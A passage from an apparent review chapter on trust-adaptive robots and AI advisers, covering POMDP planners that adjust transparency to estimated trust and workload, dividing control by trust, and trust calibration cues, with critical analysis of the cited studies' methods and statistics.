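How a robot should respond when someone takes over depends on whether that person doubts its skill or thinks it takes needless risks. Suppose a person steers a search drone away from a storm. A planner that tracks trust as a single number lowers that number and may then choose easy flights to win back her trust. That works if she doubted the drone's skill. If she thinks it takes needless risks, ten successes in clear weather won't reassure her, and she is likely to take over again on the next dangerous flight. The drone would do better to choose the safer of two locations or ask which one she prefers.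 A takeover during a mapping task, where both locations are equally risky, would more strongly suggest that she doubts its skill.

Transfer also complicates the table-clearing robot's strategy of starting with the safest object. Moving a bottle carries little risk, but Soh and colleagues' results suggest that success with a bottle raises trust with a glass less than success with a glass would raise trust with a bottle. The planner has to weigh the greater transfer from starting with the glass against the risk of breaking it.

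Planning gets harder as a system tracks more of its user's beliefs. The table-clearing planner has 112 combinations of layout and trust. Tracking trust separately for bottles, cans and glasses would raise that to 5,488, and adding a seven-level belief about the robot's intentions would raise it to 38,416. A shared task space could keep the number down, because a few quantities would determine trust in every task. Soh and colleagues had only begun to build their transfer models into a POMDP when they published the journal version.

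## Adjusting how much the system explains to trust and workload

The planners described so far change what a robot does, such as which object it picks up first. A system that only gives advice can instead vary its transparency, meaning how much information it shows about a recommendation and the reasons for it. More information can help the person catch a wrong recommendation, but it takes time and effort to read.

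The effect of transparency on trust is less certain than designers often assume. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a searchable collection of claims from research papers, contains 103 claims about transparency and trust from uncontrolled observation, and 94 of them report a rise in trust. Of the 14 claims from controlled experiments, eight report a rise and six report no effect. Several claims can come from one paper, so these aren't counts of separate studies.

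### The building search

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a planner that chooses how much information to show users. They tested it with an online game in which participants searched 15 buildings per mission as fast as they could. Half of the buildings held gunmen. Before each search, participants chose heavy or light armor. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armor and 3 seconds in light armor, but participants who met gunmen while wearing light armor were injured and lost another 20 seconds.

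A robot surveyed each building first and recommended one kind of armor. It was right 70% of the time, but participants didn't know that. It could present its advice in three ways:

- **Low transparency:** whether it had detected gunmen, and which armor to wear
- **Medium transparency:** the same, plus a bar showing how much danger its sensor had picked up
- **High transparency:** all of that, plus seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves

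The penalties make the robot's advice less useful than it looks. When the robot recommends light armor, the chance of gunmen is still 30%, so following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9.0 seconds on average.

| The robot recommends | Chance of gunmen | Expected cost of light armor | Cost of heavy armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light armor | 30% | 9.0 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armor | 70% | 17.0 seconds | 7 seconds |

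Wearing light armor saves time on average only when the chance of gunmen is below 20%, and this robot's recommendation alone never lowers the chance that far. A person who follows every recommendation spends an average of 8 seconds per building, while one who ignores the robot and always wears heavy armor spends 7. Even someone who correctly believes that the robot is right 70% of the time should therefore reject its advice to wear light armor.

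Someone who read the thermal images perfectly would average 5 seconds per building. The images would save a person who would otherwise follow the robot up to 4.8 seconds after a light-armor recommendation, but only 1.2 seconds after a heavy-armor one. They would therefore help most when the robot has just told a trusting person that a building is safe.

### Trust and workload as hidden states

Akash and colleagues use a POMDP with four hidden states, because trust and workload can each be low or high. At each building, the state can change depending on the current recommendation, whether the previous recommendation was right, and the level of transparency. The system controls only the level of transparency.

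The system treats whether the person follows the advice as evidence of trust, and how long she takes to respond as evidence of workload. The researchers assumed that trust affects only the choice, that workload affects only the response time, and that trust and workload don't influence each other, so they could fit two small models separately. The data came from the 196 people who remained after the researchers dropped 25 with very slow responses. Each person played one mission at each level of transparency.

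In the fitted model, people start with high trust 87% of the time and high workload 69% of the time. Response times average about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload, and a response faster than about 1.19 seconds suggests low workload.

Medium transparency was the most likely to lower a person's workload when it was high, and high transparency was the most likely to keep it high. Akash and colleagues suggest that low transparency can leave people without enough information to decide, so they spend longer thinking.

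More transparency did not always raise trust. In most situations, high transparency was the most likely to turn high trust into low trust, probably because the images let people see that the robot was wrong. Low transparency was usually the least likely to turn low trust into high trust, though it could be the best way to keep trust high.

The system's estimate of trust is little more than a record of whether the person took the last piece of advice. In the model, a person in the high-trust state follows the recommendation 97.9% of the time, and one in the low-trust state rejects it 99.7% of the time. If the system starts with a 50% belief that the person is in the high-trust state, a single acceptance raises that belief to 99.7%. Someone who ignores the robot and always wears heavy armor would be classed as high-trust whenever the robot happened to recommend heavy armor and low-trust whenever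 it recommended light armor.

### Choosing a level

The reward has two parts, both in seconds. One is the time lost through the choice of armor, as in the table of costs, and the other is the time taken to respond. A weight ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1 combines them:

Reward = ζ × (armor reward) + (1 − ζ) × (response-time reward)

Both rewards are negative because they count lost time. At ζ = 0.50, a second lost through a bad choice counts the same as a second spent thinking, which fits the stated aim of finishing quickly. At ζ = 0.91 it counts about 10 times as much, and at ζ = 0.95, 19 times as much.

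Solving a POMDP exactly becomes slow as the numbers of actions and observations grow, so the researchers used an approximation called Q-MDP:

1. Pretend that the system can see trust and workload directly, and calculate the long-run value of each transparency level in each of the four states. The system can't choose its future recommendations or whether they turn out right, so the calculation averages over them.
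2. For each level, average these values using the system's current belief about the four states.
3. Show the level with the highest average.

The averaging works as in the earlier example, where a robot explained itself whenever it put the probability of high trust below one third, except that each value now covers the whole series of decisions.

The shortcut assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so the system never chooses a level of explanation to learn about the person. This does little harm in this model, because one response is nearly enough to determine how much the person trusts the system.

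The reward has a bigger problem. When Akash and colleagues convert the time lost with each armor choice into rewards for each trust state, they assume that a person is equally likely to follow a right recommendation and a wrong one. The model therefore can't represent the main benefit of the thermal images, which is that they help people tell the two apart. In the model, the images help only by making people warier. Since heavy armor loses less time on average after either recommendation, the model's best possible outcome is for everyone to wear it all the time, which takes 7 seconds a building. Good use of the images could bring the average closer to 5.

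### What the policies do

With ζ = 0.50, the system never shows the images, because the added response time costs too much. It mostly uses medium transparency.

| Recommendation | Previous recommendation | What the ζ = 0.50 policy shows |
|---|---|---|
| Light armor | Wrong | Medium when high trust and high workload are both likely |
| Light armor | Right | Medium even when high trust is somewhat less likely |
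| Heavy armor | Wrong | Medium when trust is probably low, to raise it, and when trust is probably high, to keep it |
| Heavy armor | Right | Low when trust is probably high and workload low, and medium when trust is probably low or workload high |

When the robot recommends light armor, the extra information helps keep the user from following bad advice and getting injured. When it recommends heavy armor, advice that can waste at most 4 seconds, the policy always tries to increase trust.

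The other two policies put more weight on good decisions and show the images when high trust is very likely. The ζ = 0.95 policy does so more often than the ζ = 0.91 policy.

### The validation studies

Akash and colleagues tested the policies in two further online studies with the same task. In the first, 100 people (after 20 exclusions) each played one mission with fixed high transparency, one with the ζ = 0.50 policy and one with the ζ = 0.95 policy. In the second, 97 people (after seven exclusions) played with fixed medium transparency, fixed high transparency and the ζ = 0.91 policy. Mission order was random.

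| Policy | Compared with fixed high | Compared with fixed medium |
|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.50 | Worse decisions, faster responses (same people) | Only across separately recruited groups |
| ζ = 0.91 | Worse decisions, faster responses (same people) | Better decisions, slower responses (same people) |
| ζ = 0.95 | Worse decisions, faster responses (same people) | Only across separately recruited groups |

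No policy beat fixed high transparency on both measures, and the ζ = 0.91 policy did not beat fixed medium transparency on both. Akash and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the other two policies compare with fixed medium transparency. That comparison would be between the first study's 100 people and others recruited separately. Comparisons with fixed low transparency also involve separately recruited groups, because only the original 196 people played with it.

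In the researchers' statistical tests, the choice of fixed level or policy strongly affected both decisions and response time (p close to 0 for each). These tests cover all the conditions together, so they don't establish that any particular pair differs.

The results show that a designer can use ζ to move between accuracy and speed, but a fixed medium level also falls between the extremes. A fair test of adaptation would compare it with a random mixture of transparency levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people lose 110 seconds to armor choices and 20 to thinking with medium transparency, and 90 and 40 with high. A system that chose between them at random with equal odds before each building would average 100 and 30. An adaptive system that scored the same would have gained nothing from estimating trust and workload. Neither study included a random mixture.

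The model was also based on missions in which transparency stayed fixed, while the policies sometimes changed it from one building to the next. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that sudden changes might themselves affect trust and workload.

An earlier experiment from the same group did include an outcome that depends on both parts of the reward. Akash, Reid and Jain (2019), in *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, had 81 people do a similar search with a robot that was right 80% of the time and a two-minute penalty for injury. One policy was designed only to raise trust and reduce workload. The other also penalized errors, and it penalized an injury ten times as heavily as wearing protective gear needlessly.

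Both policies led to significantly fewer injuries and shorter missions than a fixed level chosen at random. Neither significantly changed the number of correct decisions, so people probably avoided injuries by wearing the gear more often than necessary. The fixed level always came in the first mission, so practice may explain part of the gain. The two policies came in random order, so practice is less likely to affect the comparison between them. People had fewer injuries with the policy that penalized errors, but they took longer to respond. The policy designed to raise trust didn't make people follow the robot more often than the fixed level did.

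### Adaptive explanation since 2025

Most recent work adapts explanations to something other than trust. One option is to adapt them to what the person already knows. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked participants whether they knew the answer to each problem before they judged an AI's solution. Those who knew the answer judged most accurately when they saw the solution alone, while those who could not solve the problem did much better with an explanation. Two people with equal trust may therefore need different amounts of information.

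Explanations can also adapt to the reader's expertise. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites explanations of a task plan for different readers, such as AI experts or people with no background. Readers tended to report better understanding after the rewrite. But when independent evaluators of the construction version tried to identify the intended kind of reader for a text, only 49.8% of their answers were right, so some of the adaptation may have been slight.

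Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, adapt explanations to people in general. They collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers about whether short texts came from a person or an AI. Each text came with a list of features to look for, but no verdict. With lists written by leading language models, people were right 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

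The researchers then trained a simulator to predict how people would judge a text after reading a given explanation. They used its predictions to train another language model, rewarding explanations that made a correct judgment more likely. In a randomized experiment, people who read the resulting explanations were right 63.7% of the time, 8% to 12% better than with explanations from other training methods. The method doesn't estimate trust, but unlike the building-search model, it can reward explanations for helping people judge correctly. A natural next experiment would be to add the individual's trust as an input.

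Showing users more of a system's reasoning has had mixed results. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) varied what an interface revealed while a person and a robot controlled movements together. Showing all of the robot's beliefs about the person's goal did not consistently improve coordination or trust more than simpler displays did. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations lowered trust compared with none, and the study suggests they may have been too long or complex. Explanations of why the agent did one thing instead of another raised trust in a system that deserved it.

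Length alone isn't a good guide, however. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), an observational study of conversations with AI assistants, warns that a general instruction to be concise can make an assistant leave out material people need, while an instruction to be comprehensive can make its answers too dense to follow. It proposes breaking the task up or asking the user which part is unclear, but nobody has yet tested these ideas in such conversations.

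Some designs come closer to combining trust and workload. A 2025 review of autonomous shipping, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, proposes adjusting the detail, timing and form of explanations to the risk at sea and the remote operator's state. Williams, Yuh and Jain, from the laboratory behind the building search, have modeled a person's trust together with her confidence in her own ability. That would help distinguish people who reject advice because they doubt the robot from those who reject it because they are sure of themselves. A later section covers systems that show extra explanations only when trust seems far too high or too low.

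### Holding information back for the person's own good

A system that shows a person less because it predicts she will do better that way is deciding for her what she needs to know, which critics can fairly call paternalistic. *Data over dialogue* (2025) explains that informed consent in medicine requires a clinician to disclose everything material to the patient's decision. The thermal images are material in this sense because they could change someone's choice of armor. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) classes some filtering of what a person can see as deception, and excuses restrictions only on choices too minor to affect the life she wants to lead.

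*Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) reports experiments in which participants could override another person's choice. Those who did so were less likely to give that person information. Designers who believe that users make mistakes may similarly tend to steer users instead of informing them.

One reply is that showing everything has drawbacks too. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) describes shared decision-making in medicine as a balance between paternalism and "consumerism", where the clinician gives the patient all the facts and leaves them to decide alone. An expert interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) described users who get 30 plots at once as "overwhelmed and angry at the AI", and said these users don't trust it either way.

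This reply justifies leaving out information that isn't worth the time it takes to read, but not hiding information because the person might use it to disagree. The ζ = 0.50 policy can do either. After heavy-armor advice, the images would save at most 1.2 seconds on average, while going from low to high workload adds about 2.3 seconds to the response, so there is a good case for leaving them out. But the policy also chooses low transparency because that keeps trust high, even though the robot is wrong in three out of ten of these cases. A person who saw an empty building in the images would be right to trust the advice less.

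Another option is to let people ask for more explanation. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) calls this the simplest approach and notes that constant explanation can cause people to overlook what matters. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) compared letting people choose when to see a machine-learning model's prediction with letting software choose for them. Each of the 545 participants classified either 20 emails as genuine or fraudulent or 20 noisy images by what they showed, with predictions available for at most 6 or 14 of the 20 items. The software showed predictions where past data suggested they would prevent the most errors.

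| | People chose | The policy chose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images | 77% | 80% |
| Accuracy on emails | 83% | 82% |
| Followed the prediction, images | 93% | 91% |
| Followed the prediction, emails | 96% | 85% |

On images, the policy did significantly better than letting people choose, by three percentage points (p = 0.025). The difference on emails was not significant. People were less willing to follow a prediction about an email when they hadn't asked for it, which may have cancelled out the policy's better choice of when to show predictions. The policy was designed for an average person and did not estimate anyone's trust.

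People who trust a system too much have the least reason to ask for its evidence, a weakness of asking that this experiment wasn't designed to measure. A sensible compromise is for the system to choose what it shows first, keep the rest one click away, and always display information that could reverse the decision. If she opened the images, the system could also infer that she wanted to check, which it couldn't infer from her accepting the advice.

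People could also agree to the adaptation in advance. *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026) recommends that adaptive systems explain which signals they monitor and why, let people opt in to particular adjustments, and summarize afterwards what triggered them. It advises against reacting to a single spike, since signs of difficulty can fluctuate within 5 to 17 seconds and may reflect only a moment's distraction. The building-search system re-estimates workload after every response, so one slow answer can change what the person sees at the next building.

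## Dividing control between person and machine by estimated trust

Some trust-adaptive systems change only their explanations, while others change how person and machine divide the work. They can reassign whole tasks, for example by giving a robot the lifting and a person the wiring. They can also shift control in the middle of a task, as when a robot stops and asks someone to guide its gripper. They can influence how closely the person monitors the machine, but only indirectly, because the person decides when to look. Monitoring can decline even when control stays the same, as when a supervisor can still stop a robot but no longer watches it closely enough to know when to.

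### Slowing down when trust drops

*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes a controller for a robot that a supervisor can steer at any moment, such as a drone following a coastline. Every three seconds, the OPTIMo model updates its estimate of the supervisor's trust. If the newest estimate is lower than the highest of the previous five by more than a set threshold, the robot slows down and smooths its steering. It returns to normal once estimated trust has risen far enough above its recent low.

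The thresholds are personal. The one for a loss is the median of the largest drops in estimated trust during the supervisor's earlier interventions. The smoothing rule is

Command sent = a · (previous command sent) + (1 − a) · (new command)

where a depends on a time constant. With ten commands a second and a time constant of half a second, a is 0.82, so only 18% of a sudden turn takes effect at once. Slower movement also gives the supervisor more time and signals hesitation, which invites her to step in. The robot then learns from her steering.

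In a test with a simulated drone, 46 people used three versions of the system, all of which learned from the users' steering. When trust dropped, the mild version slowed to 80% of normal speed, and the strong version slowed to 60% and smoothed its steering more. The third version ignored trust. On average, both trust-aware versions covered more of the target area and needed less steering from users than the third. The mild version ranked first on these two measures combined, but the differences in ranking could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

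The mild version also ranked first in people's ratings of trust and collaboration, where the differences were significant (p = 0.003). People trusted the strong version least, and many found it frustratingly slow, so a reaction meant to restore trust can reduce it. A field trial with 12 people in a self-driving research vehicle found no significant differences in ranking.

Neither test included a robot that smoothed its steering all the time. Several participants liked that the drone did not turn in and out of every small inlet, and constant smoothing might have achieved that without any estimate of trust.

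The controller also reacts only to lost trust, and Xu leaves excessive trust to future work. *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover* describes a related idea for robot arms, in which a trust model triggers changes in how the robot moves when it hands parts to a person during assembly.

### Making trust part of the goal

Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, let designers state requirements for trust along with the places a robot must visit. Instead of adding up rewards, the planner maximizes the probability of meeting the whole specification. In their example, an automated vehicle has to meet three requirements:

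- It visits three intersections in a fixed order.
- The supervisor's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, never falls below 2.
- When the vehicle arrives, the probability that her trust is 6 or 7 is at least 50%.

In the model, supervisors with lower trust take over more often, and the takeover, the type of incident and how the vehicle handled it all affect the next level of trust. The printed formula for updating the belief about a supervisor's trust averages over every response she might have given, so her actual response would not affect the update. But a later definition in the paper makes the update depend on her response.

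The requirement about low trust has a more serious problem. As printed, it applies only when the probability that trust equals 1 exceeds 100%, so it can never take effect.

Twenty-one people tried the planner in a driving simulator, on two specifications. The planner had predicted success rates of 84% and 73%, and 18 (86%) and 17 (81%) of the 21 drives succeeded. Yu and colleagues also compared its routes with the shortest routes. They report that 85% of drives on the planner's routes met the specification, compared with 77.5% on the shortest routes, and that average trust was 4.60 compared with 4.39. The 85% doesn't match the 35 successes in 42 drives, which is 83%. They give no significance test, and the 7.5-point gap is only about three drives in 40.

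The specification counts high trust on arrival as success whether or not the vehicle deserves it. The planner's trust model came from the earlier online study by Sheng and colleagues, which included no crashes, so the planner had little basis for predicting how trust responds to serious failures.

### Paying for behavior the person expects

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, published in final form in 2023, Zahra Zahedi and colleagues focus on how a supervisor monitors a robot. The robot may have information she lacks, such as that a passage is open when her map shows it as blocked. If she sees the robot enter the passage, she may stop it. The robot can avoid this by taking the route she expects or by explaining itself first, but either option makes it less efficient.

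The model has four levels of trust. If the robot follows the plan its supervisor expects, her trust rises by one level, up to the maximum, whether or not she is watching. If the robot follows its own lower-effort plan while she isn't watching, she learns only that it finished, and her trust also rises by one level. If she is watching, her trust falls by one level in the version the researchers tested.

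The experiment used a different task for each level of trust. The table shows the cost of each plan and how often people at each level chose to watch.

| Trust level | Cost of expected plan | Cost of robot's own plan | People who watched | Plan the trust-aware robot used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 8 | 6 | 72% | Expected |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 64% | Expected |
| 3 | 17 | 8 | 52% | Own |
| 4 (highest) | 500 | 19 | 23% | Own |

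At these rates of watching, the robot's own plan at level 3 raises trust 48% of the time and lowers it 52% of the time. Over a long series of tasks in the model, the supervisor is at level 4 for 57% of them, level 3 for 28% and level 2 for 15%. The robot therefore has to replace its own plan with the behavior the supervisor expects in only about one task in seven.

Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, nearly all of them students, for ten rounds each. In each round, participants either watched the robot, which let them stop it, or labeled images for extra points. If they didn't watch and the robot failed, they lost points. After each round they rated their trust, and the rating determined the next task, so the robot didn't have to estimate trust.

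The total cost, counting the robot's plans and the time people spent watching, averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with one that always did what people expected. The reported test statistic (t = 9.63) doesn't match the reported averages and spreads, which give a value nearer 3. The gap depends heavily on the highest-level task, where the expected plan has a cost of 500. Six rounds of that task account for 3,000 points, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would save on ordinary tasks.

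The results for trust depend less on that choice. In the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, significantly higher than the 0.55 with a robot that picked plans at random and the 0.39 with one that always used its own plan. Trust rose faster with the robot that always did what people expected, but the difference was not significant in a comparison of only 28 people.

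In the model, the robot's map is always correct, so people can safely stop watching. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that the map often won't be correct in practice. They suggest giving the planner a small chance of failing when nobody is watching, with a heavy penalty for failure, so that it doesn't build complete trust when that isn't warranted.

### Assigning tasks by trust in both directions

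When a team has to decide who does a whole task, the person's own reliability matters too. In *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021) distinguish natural trust, which a person has in someone or something, from artificial trust, which a robot computes about a person or another agent. Their model describes tasks by the capabilities they require and agents by the capabilities they have (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2021, *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation*).

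Suppose a task requires a steadiness of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the software assigns equal probability to every value of a worker's steadiness between 0.5 and 0.9, its trust in her for this task is 50%.

Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, assign each task to the agent with the highest expected reward. A simple version of the rule is

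Expected reward = trust in the agent × reward for success − cost of using the agent

If success is worth 10, giving the task to a person who is trusted to succeed 90% of the time, at a cost of 4, has an expected value of 5. Giving it to a robot that is trusted to succeed 70% of the time, at a cost of 1, has an expected value of 6. The robot therefore gets the task, although it is expected to fail more often.

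This approach assumes that designers can list what each task requires and measure people and robots on the same scales. The 2022 method learns the agents' capabilities over time, so it doesn't need to know them in advance. But if the software always chooses whichever agent looks best, it gets no new evidence about the others. For example, a worker who made two early mistakes might never get to show that she has improved.

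Artificial trust in this rule is an estimate of reliability. The rule leaves out the person's trust in the robot, even though she may refuse an assignment or redo the robot's work. *Human-Robot Trust Integrated Task Allocation and Symbolic Motion planning* (2018) includes that trust in the calculation. Its software estimates a person's trust in each of several robots from her previous trust, the robot's performance, the risk and her workload, among other factors. It then occasionally asks her whether to allow a reassignment.

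*Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) compared four trust models with a baseline that ignored trust. Including trust improved the performance of larger teams, but no single model suited every situation.

### When trust and reliability disagree

A rule that divides control by trust worsens the result when a person distrusts a reliable machine, because it hands control to her. It can be dangerous when she trusts an unreliable machine, because it gives that machine more control. The table illustrates both cases with the shelf-clearing robot from *When To Seek Help*. It gives the average points for each choice on a hard pickup, using that experiment's scoring and its estimates of how often people interrupt.

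The 75% row uses the robot's actual success rate. The other rows use invented rates and assume that people would let the robot try just as often.

| Robot's success rate | Tries alone, high-trust person | Tries alone, low-trust person | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.49 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.18 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 40% | −1.13 | −0.52 | 1 |

Trust changes the best choice only when the robot's success rate is between about 72% and 90%. Above that range, the robot should attempt the task even if the person often interrupts it. Below it, the robot should ask for help even if the person would leave it alone.

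A robot that always tried with high-trust people and always asked low-trust people for help would make two kinds of mistake. At a 95% success rate, asking a low-trust person earns 0.14 points less than trying. At 40%, trying with a high-trust person earns 2.13 points less than asking. The second mistake loses 15 times as many points, and it would be worse still if a failure could hurt someone. People's trust would probably fall, but only after they saw the robot fail, and people who never learn the outcomes may not adjust their trust at all.

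### Whether autonomy should follow trust

The argument for giving a machine more autonomy as trust rises, and less as it falls, depends on three premises:

1. People with low trust watch and interrupt more.
2. When trust is low, handing over control costs the team less than the interruptions would.
3. When trust is high, it is safe to leave the machine alone.

The evidence for more watching and interrupting is fairly strong, since it appears in both the monitoring rates Zahedi and colleagues measured and the choices people made about hard pickups. Both come from short games with students or other volunteers, though, and experienced operators may have other reasons to watch a machine they trust.

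Whether handing over control is better than being interrupted depends on how reliable the machine is. In the pickup example, it is better at 75% reliability but not at 95%. Handing over also gives the person fewer chances to see the machine succeed, which could keep her trust low, though participants in the pickup experiment reported higher trust after working with the robot that asked for help.

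The premise about high trust is false as a general claim, because trust reduces checking but doesn't make the machine any better at the task. Zahedi and colleagues can treat a lack of monitoring as harmless only because they assume the robot's map is correct.

The upper limit on the machine's autonomy should depend on how reliable it is at the task compared with the person, and on how much harm a failure would do. Below that limit, low trust can be a good reason for the machine to do less or to act in ways the person expects, but high trust should never raise the limit. A gap between trust and reliability is mainly a reason to give the person better evidence about the machine, because shifting control doesn't correct their mistaken view of it.

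The main difficulty with this rule is that the machine may misjudge its own reliability. A robot with an outdated map will rate a blocked route as the best, and a supervisor who stops it may know the building better. The system should therefore estimate its reliability from outcomes that someone has checked, and treat a takeover as possible evidence of a machine fault as well as a sign of low trust. For the same reason, the person should be able to take control even when the estimates favor the machine.

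## Warnings and explanations triggered by too much or too little trust

The planners described so far choose their behavior again at every step. A simpler kind of system treats everyone alike until a person's trust seems too high or too low, and only then interrupts with a warning, an explanation or a pause. Researchers call such a signal a trust calibration cue.

Designers have used two kinds of trigger, which can disagree. Under an **extreme-trust** rule, the system interrupts when the user's trust is above a fixed upper limit or below a fixed lower one. Under a **miscalibration** rule, it interrupts when the user relies on it but would do better alone, or works alone when the system would do better.

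| Her trust (0–10) | System is right | She is right alone | What she does | Extreme-trust rule | Miscalibration rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 95% | 70% | Relies on it | Interrupts | Stays quiet |
| 6 | 50% | 75% | Relies on it | Stays quiet | Interrupts |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | Works alone | Interrupts | Stays quiet |
| 6 | 90% | 75% | Works alone | Stays quiet | Interrupts |

A rule triggered by miscalibrated trust needs more information than one triggered by extreme trust, which needs only a trust rating. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of the system's performance.

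### Trust calibration cues for a drone

The best-known rule for identifying miscalibrated trust comes from *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020). It compares the system's and the person's real chances of success at a task with the person's estimates of those chances. A person over-trusts the system if she thinks it is better at the task when she is actually better, and under-trusts it if she thinks she is better when the system is.

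The software can't observe the user's estimates directly, so it infers them from her choice. If she hands a task to the system, she presumably thinks it will do better than she would. The software then compares her actual success rate with the system's to check whether she is mistaken. Because one bad choice could be a slip, the cue appears only if she wrongly chooses the system and also did so on at least one of the previous two tasks.

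The rule detects poor reliance and labels it over-trust. Treating reliance as trust is common in this research. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ.

To test the rule, Okamura and Yamada had people fly a simulated drone along a road and check it for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road image or inspected it themselves. They knew that people inspecting by hand were right 75% of the time on average. The drone was right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints, but then a thunderstorm began and its success rate dropped to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout.

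Four groups received different cues when the software detected over-trust, and a fifth received none. The text message read "This choice might not be a good idea." The table shows how often people inspected the road by hand and how often the final report was right, regardless of who made it. The storm figures cover checkpoints 10 to 15.

| Cue | People | By hand, good weather | By hand, storm | Reports right, storm |
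|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Text message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people barely changed their behavior in the storm, even though they could see that the reliability indicator had dropped. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more by hand in the storm than in good weather, but only the text message group inspected significantly more by hand than the group without cues. The software flagged 45% of the text message group at checkpoint 10 and 7% at checkpoint 15. In the cartoon-eyes group, the share rose from 47% to 63%.

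Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it mentioned the choice and so pointed people toward the other option, whereas the other cues only signaled that something was wrong.

The text message group scored significantly higher than the group without cues on sensitivity, a measure of how well the reports separated roads with potholes from roads without (0.92 against 0.38, adjusted p = 0.04). But accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups (p = 0.18). The gain in accuracy is probably still real. People inspecting by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time, so increasing the share of inspections done by hand from 22% to 63% should raise accuracy from about 58% to 73%, which is close to what happened.

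Detection was easy in the experiment because the researchers set the drone's reliability themselves and assumed that people would do better than the drone in the storm. In practice, the rule warned anyone who pressed the "Auto" button at least twice in three checkpoints during bad weather. Okamura and Yamada suggest estimating a person's own success rate from practice runs. A system that has both the person's and the drone's success rates could also make manual inspection the default in a storm, but a cue has the advantage of leaving the decision with the person and not bothering those who already work by hand.

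Every cue in the experiment was also correct. Participants may have rechecked the weather and the indicator, or simply obeyed the message. If they obeyed it, a false warning in good weather would have influenced them just as easily, and they would have been relying on the warning instead of the drone.

Another weakness is that the analysis excludes the 78 of 194 recruits who flew off the route and ran out of time. They had already been randomly assigned to groups. Cues that led to more manual inspections could have affected who finished, because a manual inspection takes about 15 seconds and an automatic one about 10.

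People also choose automation for reasons other than trust, such as saving effort. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the person's success rate by a factor γ before comparing it with the automation's. If she is busy with something else and γ is 0.6, a success rate of 75% counts as 45%. That is below the drone's 50%, so the software would not warn her.

Okamura's later dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), reports two more experiments with the text message. In one, conditions alternated so that people were prone first to one error and then to the other. In the other, people steered a drone continuously instead of making separate choices. Okamura reports that the method worked in both.

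### Predicting whether a cue will help

A cue can be correct and still useless. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, object that the drone rule only counts past mistakes and ignores what a person has learned about which tasks suit the AI. Their method, Pred-RC, works in three steps:

1. A model trained on other people's choices predicts how likely this person is to give the current task to the AI, once with a cue and once without.
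2. The software compares each prediction with the AI's chance of success.
3. It shows the cue if that would narrow the gap by more than a set amount.

Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of success. The model predicts an 80% chance that the person will hand over the task if she sees nothing, and a 50% chance if she sees the AI's confidence. Showing the confidence would shrink the gap between her chance of handing over the task and the AI's chance of success from 50 points to 20, so the software shows it unless the designers require a reduction of more than 30 points.

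Fukuchi and Yamada tested Pred-RC with distorted images of letters and digits that people could either read themselves or leave to an AI. The AI had learned from only two of the four kinds of image, and was 90% and 60% accurate on those and 0% accurate on the others. The researchers compared 52 people using Pred-RC with 151 people who had seen cues at random moments. When cues were timed randomly, people's decisions about when to use the AI got worse as cues became rarer, but this did not happen with Pred-RC (p = 0.007 for the difference between the trends).

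Unlike the building-search studies, this one compared adaptive timing with random timing. But the comparison group came from an earlier round, in which the researchers collected the model's training data, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two versions.

Pred-RC is designed to match a person's reliance on the AI to the AI's success rate, which is also a slightly wrong target. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 60%, she should always rely on the AI and be right 70% of the time. If she relies on it for only 70% of the tasks, she is right 67% of the time. This matters little for the images, where the AI's estimated chance of success was usually close to 0% or 100%, but it would matter for harder judgments.

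### Explanations for people with very low or very high trust

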